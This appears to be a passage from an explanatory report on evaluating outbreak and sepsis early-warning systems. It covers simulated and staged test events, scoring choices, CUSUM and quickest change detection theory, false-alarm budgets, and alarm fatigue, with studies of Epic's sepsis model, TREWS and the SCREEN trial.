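Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025), at Germany's public health institute, had no agreed record of when COVID-19 outbreaks had occurred. In *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, they ran three labelling methods over the case counts and took a majority vote. A machine-learning detector trained on those labels found 85% of the outbreak days in the national data, against 17% for EARS, a standard method that compares each day's count with the previous week.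 But the researchers scored both detectors against the same kind of labels the machine-learning detector had learned from, so some of its advantage over EARS probably comes from imitating the labelling method.

### Adding simulated outbreaks to real data

An evaluator who has too few real events can simulate more. Mandl, Reis and Cassa (2004), in *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, add simulated outbreaks to real daily counts of hospital visits. The evaluator chooses the outbreak's size, length and growth rate, runs the detector, then removes the added cases and repeats the test with the outbreak on different days, to cover different stretches of real background. To measure false alarms, the evaluator runs the detector on the same data with nothing added.

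In one experiment, a hospital averaged 137 emergency visits a day, and the threshold allowed about one false alert a month. Larger outbreaks were easier to detect. Widening the period that the detector examined from one day to a week more than doubled its sensitivity without increasing false alarms. The researchers also warn that a seven-day average can smooth away an outbreak lasting two or three days, so which detector performs best depends partly on the length of the simulated outbreaks.

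Jackson and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale. They created 310 outbreak patterns, lasting from one day to 32 and adding between 5 and 50 cases, and inserted each into four real series at 183 starting dates. At one alert per 100 days, the best of six algorithms detected 54% of the outbreaks and the worst 34%. The best one detected 85% when the background was two patients a day but only 28% when it was 60, so a vendor could report either figure as the algorithm's sensitivity, depending on the background used in the test.

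Any average over test events depends on the mix of events in the test. The 2026 review *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* pooled studies of outbreak surveillance and found an average detection rate of 91%, but only about 30% for Ebola.

Simulated events can easily outnumber the real ones they stand for. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* covers eight diseases with 7,008 injected outbreaks but only 28 real public health emergencies. Twenty of the 28 were mumps, and none were measles, malaria or hepatitis A. So few real events cannot show how closely the simulated outbreaks resemble real ones. *Building test data from real outbreaks for evaluating detection algorithms* proposes rescaling the curves of historical outbreaks instead of inventing shapes, which would partly solve this problem.

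Simulation also skips steps that can fail. Mandl and colleagues added the extra cases directly to the counts, but a real patient may describe the symptoms vaguely and be put in the wrong category. Simulating the background too can make detection even easier. In the simulations in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025), an imperfect diagnostic test did about as well as a perfect one when other infections occurred at a steady level. When those infections had outbreaks, accuracy fell as the test got worse and as the other infections became more common.

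### Staged attacks

Security teams can attack their own systems and see whether the detector responds, instead of simulating the data an attack would produce. A staged attack passes through the whole detection chain, including the steps that injected data skips. The weakness is that the people running the exercise choose attacks they already know.

Axelsson reviews a large early exercise of this type, in which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory built a simulated network, generated traffic modelled on a real Air Force base and a research institute, and inserted attacks. The best-scoring detector caught between about 20% and 90% of the attacks, depending on which results one looks at. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

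Their false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspects this was because the laboratory varied the attacks between training and testing but left the ordinary traffic the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behaviour. He could not check this because US export rules prevented him from getting the data. Real attackers are also likely to be harder to catch than staged ones, since they can study a commercial product's detection rules and change their methods to avoid them.

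### What counts as a hit

Two evaluators can run the same detector on the same data and report very different results if one counts outbreaks and the other counts days. Mandl and colleagues give the example of a five-day outbreak that triggers alerts on three of the days. The first evaluator records one success, while the second records three successes and two misses. In the German COVID-19 comparison, the EARS method that found 17% of the outbreak days raised at least one alert in 85% of the outbreaks.

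Hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has the same problem with false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays scored by a widely used model from the records company Epic. They first used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the usual method, and then evaluated every prediction separately. The positive predictive value was 14.5% by patient and 4% by prediction.

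They also compared the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. A nurse deciding whether a particular alert is real needs the figure by prediction.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three ways of evaluating sepsis prediction models. For example, a patient might develop sepsis 40 hours after admission, with a model producing a risk score every hour.

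- Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score at a set time before onset. With a six-hour horizon, that is the score at hour 34.
- Peak-score evaluation uses the highest score from any time before onset.
- Continuous evaluation uses every hourly score. An alert in the last six hours before onset is correct, and an earlier one is false.

Researchers trained a model on American intensive care records and applied it to 40,132 stays in Berlin, 10.3% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC there was 0.67 with continuous evaluation, about the same with peak scores, and 0.61 with a fixed horizon. Continuous evaluation had given 0.84 on the American data, so the change of country affected the AUROC more than the scoring method did.

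Part of the variation comes from patients who never develop sepsis, because they have no onset to count back from. If the evaluator counts back from discharge, a fixed-horizon test uses these patients' scores from when they are nearly well enough to leave, and the model easily classifies them as low-risk. The evaluator can instead match each of them to a sepsis patient and use that patient's onset time. Matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 on the American data. It raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.04 on the American data and 0.08 in Berlin, because patients who stay longer have more chances to reach a high score by luck, and matching shortens the period that counts.

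The result also depends on the horizon. On the American data, the highest fixed-horizon AUROC was 0.92, for predictions one hour before onset, when the signs are clearest and doctors have the least time to act. Fixed-horizon evaluation also requires knowing when sepsis will start, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. The researchers prefer continuous evaluation because it is the closest of the three methods to hourly monitoring.

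### When experts disagree about the event

These comparisons depend on agreement about which patients had sepsis and when it began. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compared the standard clinical definitions with a set of reference labels and found that the definitions detected only about 55% of sepsis onsets, mostly flagging the others late or not at all. A model can therefore be penalized for a correct alert when the definition is wrong.

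Small changes to the definition of an event can alter both the test set and the result. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, the number of intensive care admissions available for training ranged from 737 to 1,861, depending on how the researchers defined sepsis onset and the time window around it.

Some definitions of sepsis also depend on what doctors do, such as giving antibiotics. A model can then score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. One check is to drop every prediction made after doctors began to act. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* did this for several definitions. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing predictions made after the order for antibiotics and blood cultures did not lower the AUROC. Removing those made after the first order for a lactate test,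 which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, reduced it to 0.75.

A ministry would face similar arguments about how many linked cases make an outbreak and what day it began. It should settle the definition, the time window and the unit of counting before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever version favours the detector it wants to buy.

### Testing a false-alarm budget on new data

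An evaluator can test a threshold by choosing it on data from one period and counting the errors in a later one. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, did this with share prices. Economists use a statistical test that flags a price when it is accelerating too fast to be random movement. Singh used models to predict, for each of 350 American shares, whether the test would start flagging it within the next ten trading days.

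Singh set false-alarm budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per share per year of trading. Across 350 shares, the middle budget allows about 350 false alerts a year. For each budget, Singh chose a threshold on half a year of data and applied it unchanged to a later half-year. A gap of 140 trading days separated the two periods so that they shared no information. The experiment covered five test periods between July 2009 and December 2011. Singh trained one model on a small sample balanced between events and non-events, and another of the same type on all the data.

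| Budget (false alerts per security-year) | Balanced sample: measured | Balanced sample: events caught | All data: measured | All data: events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 1.16 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 1.51 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 1.84 | 40.5% |

The balanced model's false alerts stayed within about a fifth of its budget, above or below. The model trained on all the data produced more than twice the false alerts allowed by the smallest budget. Scores in the later periods were distributed differently from those in the earlier ones, so a threshold that was right for one half-year was somewhat off for the next. Singh concedes that no independent record documents the choice of the balanced model, so its close match to the budget may be partly due to selection.

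A budget controls only false alarms, and even the largest one left more than half of the events undetected. For the events it detected, the balanced model had a median lead time of five to seven trading days.

The measured rates are averages over only five periods. In one of them, the second half of 2010, the model trained on all the data ranked shares almost backwards, with an AUROC of 0.137. A routine check for unusual inputs would not have caught this failure, because the input data had shifted less than in another period where the ranking did not reverse.

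## Choosing how long to wait before alerting

Most early-warning systems check fresh data every day or every week, so the threshold also determines how long they wait before alerting. A strict threshold may delay the alert to the ministry until the fifth week of an outbreak, while a loose one may alert it in the first week but also produce false alarms from many districts without outbreaks. The error rates given so far describe a single check and don't account for the option of waiting for next week's data.

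### The same cut-off every week

The simplest rule compares each week's count with a fixed cut-off and ignores earlier weeks. Factories have used charts of this kind since Walter Shewhart introduced them in the 1920s. Suppose the ministry converts each district's count into standard deviations above its usual level and alerts at 3. If counts follow a normal distribution, a quiet week exceeds 3 about once in 740, so one district has a false alarm about every 14 years and a hundred districts have about seven a year. At the middle setting's false positive rate of 1%, at least one of a hundred quiet districts raises a false alarm in 63% of weeks.

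The rule is also slow to detect a small, lasting increase. If an outbreak raises a district's count by one standard deviation, the count has only a 2.3% chance of passing the cut-off each week, and the average wait for an alert is 44 weeks.

A persistence rule alerts only when the score stays high for several checks in a row. At the loose setting, a quiet district crosses the line 5% of the time. If its weeks were independent, it would cross two weeks in a row only 0.25% of the time, which would reduce 260 false alarms a year to about 13. But weeks are not independent. A bad flu season can keep a count high for a month, and then a second crossing adds little evidence. The rule also delays every alert by at least a week.

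Holding back an alarm after the first threshold crossing can still lower net costs. It did so in Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues' tests on business process records, because some crossings came from unstable predictions. Health officials use similar rules. The standard for dating the start of the flu season in *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* combines an automated warning with the values in the weeks that follow.

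### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Under a persistence rule, a week just below the cut-off counts for no more than an ordinary week. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for quality control, keeps a running total instead. Each week the ministry calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and alerts when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is this week's count in standard deviations above the usual level, S_(t−1) is last week's total, and k is an allowance subtracted every week. In a quiet district x_t averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total down. The floor at zero matters because a long quiet spell would otherwise build up a large negative total, and an outbreak would have to cancel it before the total could rise.

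For example, a district might usually have 20 cases a week with a standard deviation of 5, and use k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Week | Cases | x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 29 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

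The total passes 4 in week 8, the fifth week of raised counts. No single week comes near the 35 cases that a cut-off of three standard deviations requires.

The usual advice is to set k at half the increase that the operator wants to detect (Bourazas 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides), so a value of 0.5 suits an increase of one standard deviation. The choice of h then depends on the average run length, the average time a monitoring rule runs before it alerts. This should be long in a quiet district and short once an outbreak begins. The software company SAS publishes tables of both run lengths, which give the figures below for a chart with k = 0.5 that detects only increases. The false alarms per year are for 100 districts checked weekly.

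| h | Weeks between false alarms, one district | False alarms a year, 100 districts | Weeks to detect a rise of 1 SD | Weeks to detect a rise of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 16 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 6 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 2 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Textbooks often give run lengths half as long because they use a pair of charts to detect both rises and falls. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 for h = 5, and the matching figure for h = 4 is 168. These run lengths mean about 11 and 31 false alarms a year across the country, half of them for unusually few cases. A ministry that used these figures for a chart that detects only rises would expect twice as many false alarms as it gets.

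The next table compares the three rules at the same false-alarm rate, one per 931 weeks in each district. It assumes that counts are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | Weeks to detect 1 SD | 2 SD | 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week above 3.07 SD | 52 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Two weeks running above 1.83 SD | 29 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a small, lasting increase five times as fast as the single-week rule, but the single-week rule is slightly faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations. A ministry concerned about both kinds of increase can use both rules, provided it counts the false alarms from each.

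### The shortest possible delay

Page wanted a rule that was easy to use, and mathematicians later worked out how close his rule comes to the best possible one. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews their results. The theory assumes that observations follow one known distribution until an unknown moment and another known distribution afterwards.

Page's general rule uses the likelihood ratio L(x), the same ratio of outbreak-week to quiet-week frequency that gave the slope of the ROC curve. The rule is

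W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log L(x_t))

with an alert when W_t reaches a threshold. For an increase of one standard deviation in normal data, log L(x) is x − 0.5, so the chart in the worked example is a special case of this rule.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how short the delay can be in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment after the least helpful history. If the average time between false alarms must be at least γ, then for large γ the answer is approximately

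shortest worst-case delay ≈ log γ / D

where D is the average evidence, measured as log L, that each observation adds after the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this as γ grows. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) credits Moustakides with the proof, in 1986, that CUSUM is exactly optimal on this measure at any false-alarm rate.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms much rarer adds comparatively little delay. In the SAS figures, raising h from 4 to 6 makes false alarms 7.6 times rarer. For a one-standard-deviation increase, D is 0.5, so the formula predicts 4.1 extra weeks of delay, and the table shows 4.0. The formula is less accurate for the total delay because it omits a constant that matters less as γ grows. At h = 5, it predicts 13.7 weeks, while the table shows 10.4.

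Small changes take much longer to detect. D is half the square of the increase, measured in standard deviations, so halving the increase roughly quadruples the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see on the graph. An optimal rule needed about 500 observations to detect it.

### What a week of waiting costs

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, treated the moment of change as random, with a known chance of occurring at each step. The best rule then calculates p_t, the probability that the change has already happened given all the data so far, and alerts when p_t reaches a fixed line. That line minimises

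average delay + λ × probability of a false alarm

where λ is the price of a false alarm in units of delay. If λ is 10, one false alarm is as bad as ten weeks of waiting. A cheaper false alarm, or a more expensive week, lowers the line. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a one-standard-deviation increase, cutting the probability of a false alarm a thousandfold, from 0.56% to 0.00056%, doubled the average delay from 14 steps to 28.

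Putting a dollar cost on delay also changes the cost-loss rule, which compared sending a team now with never sending one. Suppose that next week's count will look alarming in 80% of districts with an outbreak and 10% of those without, and that a week's delay reduces the averted loss from $500,000 to $450,000. In a district with a 4% chance of an outbreak, sending a team now breaks even on average. Waiting a week, and sending a team only if the new count looks alarming, saves about $11,800. If the ministry can wait one week, it should send a team immediately only when the chance of an outbreak is above about 12%. If a week's delay costs $200,000 instead of $50,000, that threshold falls to about 7%. The original 4% threshold is right only when the ministry cannot wait or would learn nothing by waiting.

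Most of these results assume that the change is permanent, whereas outbreaks grow, peak and end. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* notes that the classical measures may not suit cases where a change detected after a certain window counts as missed. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes an acceptable delay first and then minimises false alarms, which reverses the usual order. This is often more natural for a ministry. If it must detect an increase of two standard deviations within about four weeks on average, the SAS figures suggest setting h = 5 and expecting six false alarms a year.

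### What an average run length leaves out

Even when false alarms are an average of 931 weeks apart, a district can have one much sooner. With CUSUM the chance of a false alarm is roughly the same every week, so about 5% of districts will have one in the first year and half will have one within 12 or 13 years.

A requirement on the average run length alone would permit far worse. A rule could ignore the data and toss a coin, alerting in week 1 on heads and in week 1,861 on tails. Its average run length would also be 931 weeks, yet half the country would receive a false alarm in the first week. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) criticizes the standard measure for permitting such "front-loaded" false alarms and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

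*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a rule that meets both requirements. With a threshold of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A steps, and the chance of one within m steps is at most m/A. If a ministry with weekly data set A at 5,200, each district would have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

The argument behind such guarantees is short. The Shiryaev-Roberts score, a relative of CUSUM, follows

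R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × L(x_t)

In quiet weeks L averages exactly 1, so R grows by one a week on average. If the rule alerts only when R reaches A, the average number of quiet weeks before an alert is at least A. An e-detector is any score whose average in quiet conditions is at most the average number of steps taken, whatever the stopping rule. The 2026 method calculates a score against each distribution in a class of possible quiet-week distributions and uses the smallest score. The guarantee then holds whichever distribution in the class is the true one, which is useful to a ministry that never knows its baseline exactly.

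General guarantees tend to set thresholds higher than necessary. In CUSUM, a threshold of log γ is enough to ensure an average of at least γ weeks before a false alarm, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) uses it in presenting Lorden's proof. For 931 weeks that gives 6.8, although the SAS tables show that 5 is enough when the data are normal. The higher threshold delays detection of a one-standard-deviation increase by nearly four weeks. The guarantee doesn't apply if an ordinary flu season produces counts that no distribution in the chosen class allows.

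Lorden's measure of delay assumes the worst possible history before the change, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls pessimistic. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, the average delay given no alert before the change, still taken at the worst moment for the change. The problem of minimizing this delay had exact solutions only in special cases until Tajer solved it for any false-alarm level in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026). The best rules use a score like R with a threshold that may change over time. In one model with yes-or-no observations, the optimum beats every constant threshold in the usual family of rules. Tajer assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, so for outbreak data the result is more useful as a benchmark than as a working rule.

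### Two rules used in public health

All these methods require an estimate of what is normal for a given week. A CUSUM that used the same baseline all year would alert every winter.

EARS, the standard method in the German COVID-19 comparison, is the Early Aberration Reporting System of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for its three main versions:

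- C1 subtracts the average of the previous seven counts from the latest count, divides by their standard deviation, and alerts above 3.
- C2 does the same but leaves a gap, using the counts from three to nine days earlier.
- C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on each of the latest three days, and alerts above 2.

The gap helps when cases rise gradually. Suppose a clinic records 10, 8, 12, 9, 11, 10 and 10 cases over a week, then 13, 14 and 15 over the next three days. On the last day C1 is only 2.1, because the 13 and 14 have already raised its baseline average and spread. C2, which still uses the first seven days, is 3.9 and triggers an alert.

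A cut-off of three standard deviations causes more false alarms here than one might expect, because seven counts give a poor estimate of the usual level and spread. With independent, normally distributed counts, C1 and C2 would exceed 3 on about 1.5% of quiet days, compared with 0.13% if the ministry knew the baseline exactly. For 100 districts checked daily, that is about 560 false alarms a year instead of 50.

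Because its baseline moves forward over time, EARS needs no seasonal model, and *FluBreaks* notes that a shorter baseline gives more protection from seasonal change. But EARS doesn't correct for past outbreaks, so a recent one inflates the baseline and can hide the next. Small counts can also raise alerts. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.2, one case after a week of zeros scores 5, which is enough for an alert. New York City's version, described in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, raises the minimum to 1, so an alert after a week of zeros takes three cases. It also adjusts for the total number of emergency visits.

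The Farrington algorithm, which the UK Health Security Agency uses, needs much more history. The 1996 original, as *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* describes it, is a regression with a linear trend that allows counts to vary more than pure chance would suggest. The current version, set out in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, fits five years of weekly counts with a trend and a yearly pattern of ten seasonal levels. From these it calculates an expected count μ and an upper limit U that a quiet week should exceed only 0.5% of the time. The exceedance score is

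X = (count − μ) / (U − μ)

and a week with X of 1 or more raises an alert. If the model expects 10 cases and the limit is 18, a week with 20 cases scores 1.25.

The Farrington algorithm also corrects for past outbreaks. When a past count is far above the model's prediction, with a standardised residual above 2.58, the algorithm divides that count's weight by the square of the residual. A week with a residual of 4 therefore gets a sixteenth of its normal weight, so last year's epidemic raises this year's limit only slightly.

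The choice between the two depends largely on the data. In *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, Brazil's dengue programme chose EARS because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted its longer records. C1, C2 and Farrington all judge the latest count by itself, so all three are slow to detect a small, lasting increase.

### Many districts and many diseases

A 0.5% false positive rate gives the ministry 26 false alarms a year for one disease. At the same rate, monitoring 28 diseases, as China's national system does, would give 728. To get back to 26, the ministry has to make false alarms 28 times rarer for each disease. With a single-week rule and normally distributed counts, this raises the cut-off from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.6. With CUSUM, by Lorden's formula, it adds nearly seven weeks to the delay in detecting an increase of one standard deviation,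 but under two weeks for an increase of two.

Dividing the false-alarm budget equally is rarely best. The ministry can give a larger share to diseases for which a missed outbreak would do the most harm, and to districts where outbreaks are more common. China originally recommended the same thresholds at every level of its disease control network, which produced many false alarms. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and challenges in infectious disease surveillance and early warning*, recommend using local studies to set thresholds instead.

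The British system described in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* also ranks its alerts, listing the flagged diseases in order of their exceedance scores. Ranking shows investigators which alerts to look at first, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

District counts often rise and fall together. This doesn't change the average of 26 false alarms a year, but many of them may come in the same few weeks. A shared increase can also be a real event that is too small for any one district's chart to detect quickly. If every district's count rises by half a standard deviation, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes 38 weeks on average to alert in any given district. If the hundred districts are of similar size and otherwise vary independently, the national total rises by five of its own standard deviations, and the same rule applied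 to that total alerts within about two weeks.

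## Matching the number of alerts to the people who answer them

The run lengths and false-alarm budgets described so far assume that somebody acts on every alert. People who receive many false alerts tend to answer later ones more slowly, check them less carefully or ignore them. This is called alarm fatigue, and the guards at Y-12 had reached the point of ignoring alerts.

Alarm fatigue can make a stricter threshold the better choice. If a timely response averts $5 million, the ministry's middle setting saves $22.3 million a year and the strict one $18.0 million. But if investigators tire of the middle setting's 57 alerts and follow up only some of them, without knowing which are real, the saving shrinks in proportion. If they follow up fewer than 81% of the alerts, the strict setting saves more.

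### Measuring alarm fatigue

The simplest measure is the alert burden, the number of alerts each responder must handle per shift or per day. In one count, American clinicians handled 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them, or about 52 seconds per alert.

The override rate is the share of alerts that recipients dismiss without following the recommendation. For drug-safety warnings it ranges from 49% to 96%. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if 88% of alerts are false, staff who judged every alert correctly would override 88% of them. The important figure is how often staff override real alerts, which a hospital can learn only by reviewing its records.

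Response time is the gap between an alert and the first action on it. If it lengthens over several months while the share of real alerts stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause, although a staff shortage would look similar.

A low positive predictive value does not always produce alert fatigue. Staff in China's counties kept answering hand, foot and mouth disease warnings promptly, although very few pointed to an outbreak. Each county averaged roughly 20 of these warnings a year, as many alerts as a hospital ward can get in a day, and the first check was quick.

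### How many alerts a sepsis model raises

Hospital sepsis alerts are the best-measured case. Epic's first sepsis model rescored every patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. At a threshold score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. That is a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff at the hospital studied would have had about 22 newly flagged patients a day, 19 of them without sepsis.

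Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, of the 2,552 patients, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. If staff had re-examined patients at each high score to find sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

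Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company considered a higher one appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold from a score of 6 to 8 would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at 6 and would have missed more at 8. The underlying problem was the model itself, which had an AUROC of 0.63 in the Michigan test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

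Part of the sepsis model's apparent accuracy also came from doctors' decisions to test or treat patients. When it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using the scores it produced in live use during 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold.

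*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested the same version on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The software ran without showing staff the scores, so they could not change their behaviour in response. The threshold of 9 in the table best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

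| Model and place | Threshold score | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Share of stays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 6 | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Second version, Michigan | 14 | 60% | 13% | 19% |
| Second version, Oregon | 29 | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| Second version, Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 60% | 25% | 8% |
| Second version, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 82% | 11% | 21% |

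The shares flagged in the four middle rows follow from the sensitivity, specificity and base rate that Wong and colleagues report. The two Michigan rows use different definitions of sepsis, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the better model found far more cases without reducing the alert workload.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is back, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

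These figures all count each stay once, but staff see individual alerts. At another hospital, Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the four health systems, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, 24 to 69 for each case in the next four hours, and four to eight for each case at any time in the stay.

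In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 9 flagged about 42,000 stays in five and a half months and found 4,800 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. A stricter threshold caught 60% of the cases, or about 3,500, and one in five of its alerts was real, which implies about 17,500 flagged stays. The looser threshold therefore adds 24,600 alerts to find 1,300 more patients, and only about 5% of these are real. By the cost-loss rule, the added alerts are worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 18 times as bad as a needless review. Sepsis is deadly enough that this may well be true, but the alerts help only if somebody reviews them.

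### Whether the alerts help patients

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares two children's emergency departments before and after a sepsis alert was introduced. The alert interrupted a nurse, and clinicians then called a short team meeting about the child. Sepsis occurred in about three of every 1,000 visits, and the model predicted less well in use than its vendor had reported.

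The average time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 minutes to 102, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-minute improvement to no change. Children received intravenous fluids 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes between the two periods could also have affected the results. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2024, when the pandemic was altering who came to emergency departments.

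The most favourable example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. A clinician who receives a TREWS alert evaluates the patient in the tool and either confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. A 2022 study followed TREWS at five hospitals for two years, covering 469,419 patient visits and 9,805 sepsis cases. TREWS flagged 82% of the cases, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

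When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients received antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment, than when clinicians dismissed the alert or never evaluated it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts waited longer.

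These figures show that busy clinicians will use an alert system for years, and that prompt confirmation is associated with prompt treatment. They can't show that the alerts caused the earlier treatment, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, while one who dismisses it has decided, rightly or wrongly, that antibiotics aren't urgent. Alerts may also have gone unanswered where the care team was small or overwhelmed, as Freethink suggests, and those patients might have done worse anyway. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and still call the result an association.

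A randomised trial can separate the effect of an alert from that of the doctor's own suspicion. The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia did so with a much simpler rule, which triggers an alert when a patient meets at least two of three bedside criteria. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design, in which the software ran on 45 wards in five hospitals but at first hid its alerts from staff. Every two months another five wards, in random order, began to see them, until all 45 did. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospitals had trained both and expected them to acknowledge it.

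*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) reports that the trial covered 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them in the group with visible alerts. Significantly fewer patients in that group died in hospital within 90 days. A commentator in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that the paper gives the relative reduction but does not address whether the absolute reduction is large enough to matter. If 4% of ward patients die, for example, cutting deaths by a tenth saves four patients per thousand. Some wards also took COVID-19 patients during the trial, which complicates any comparison between its early and late months. Even so, the trial is better evidence than TREWS that an alert can save lives, and its alerts came from a crude score and had to be answered by staff.

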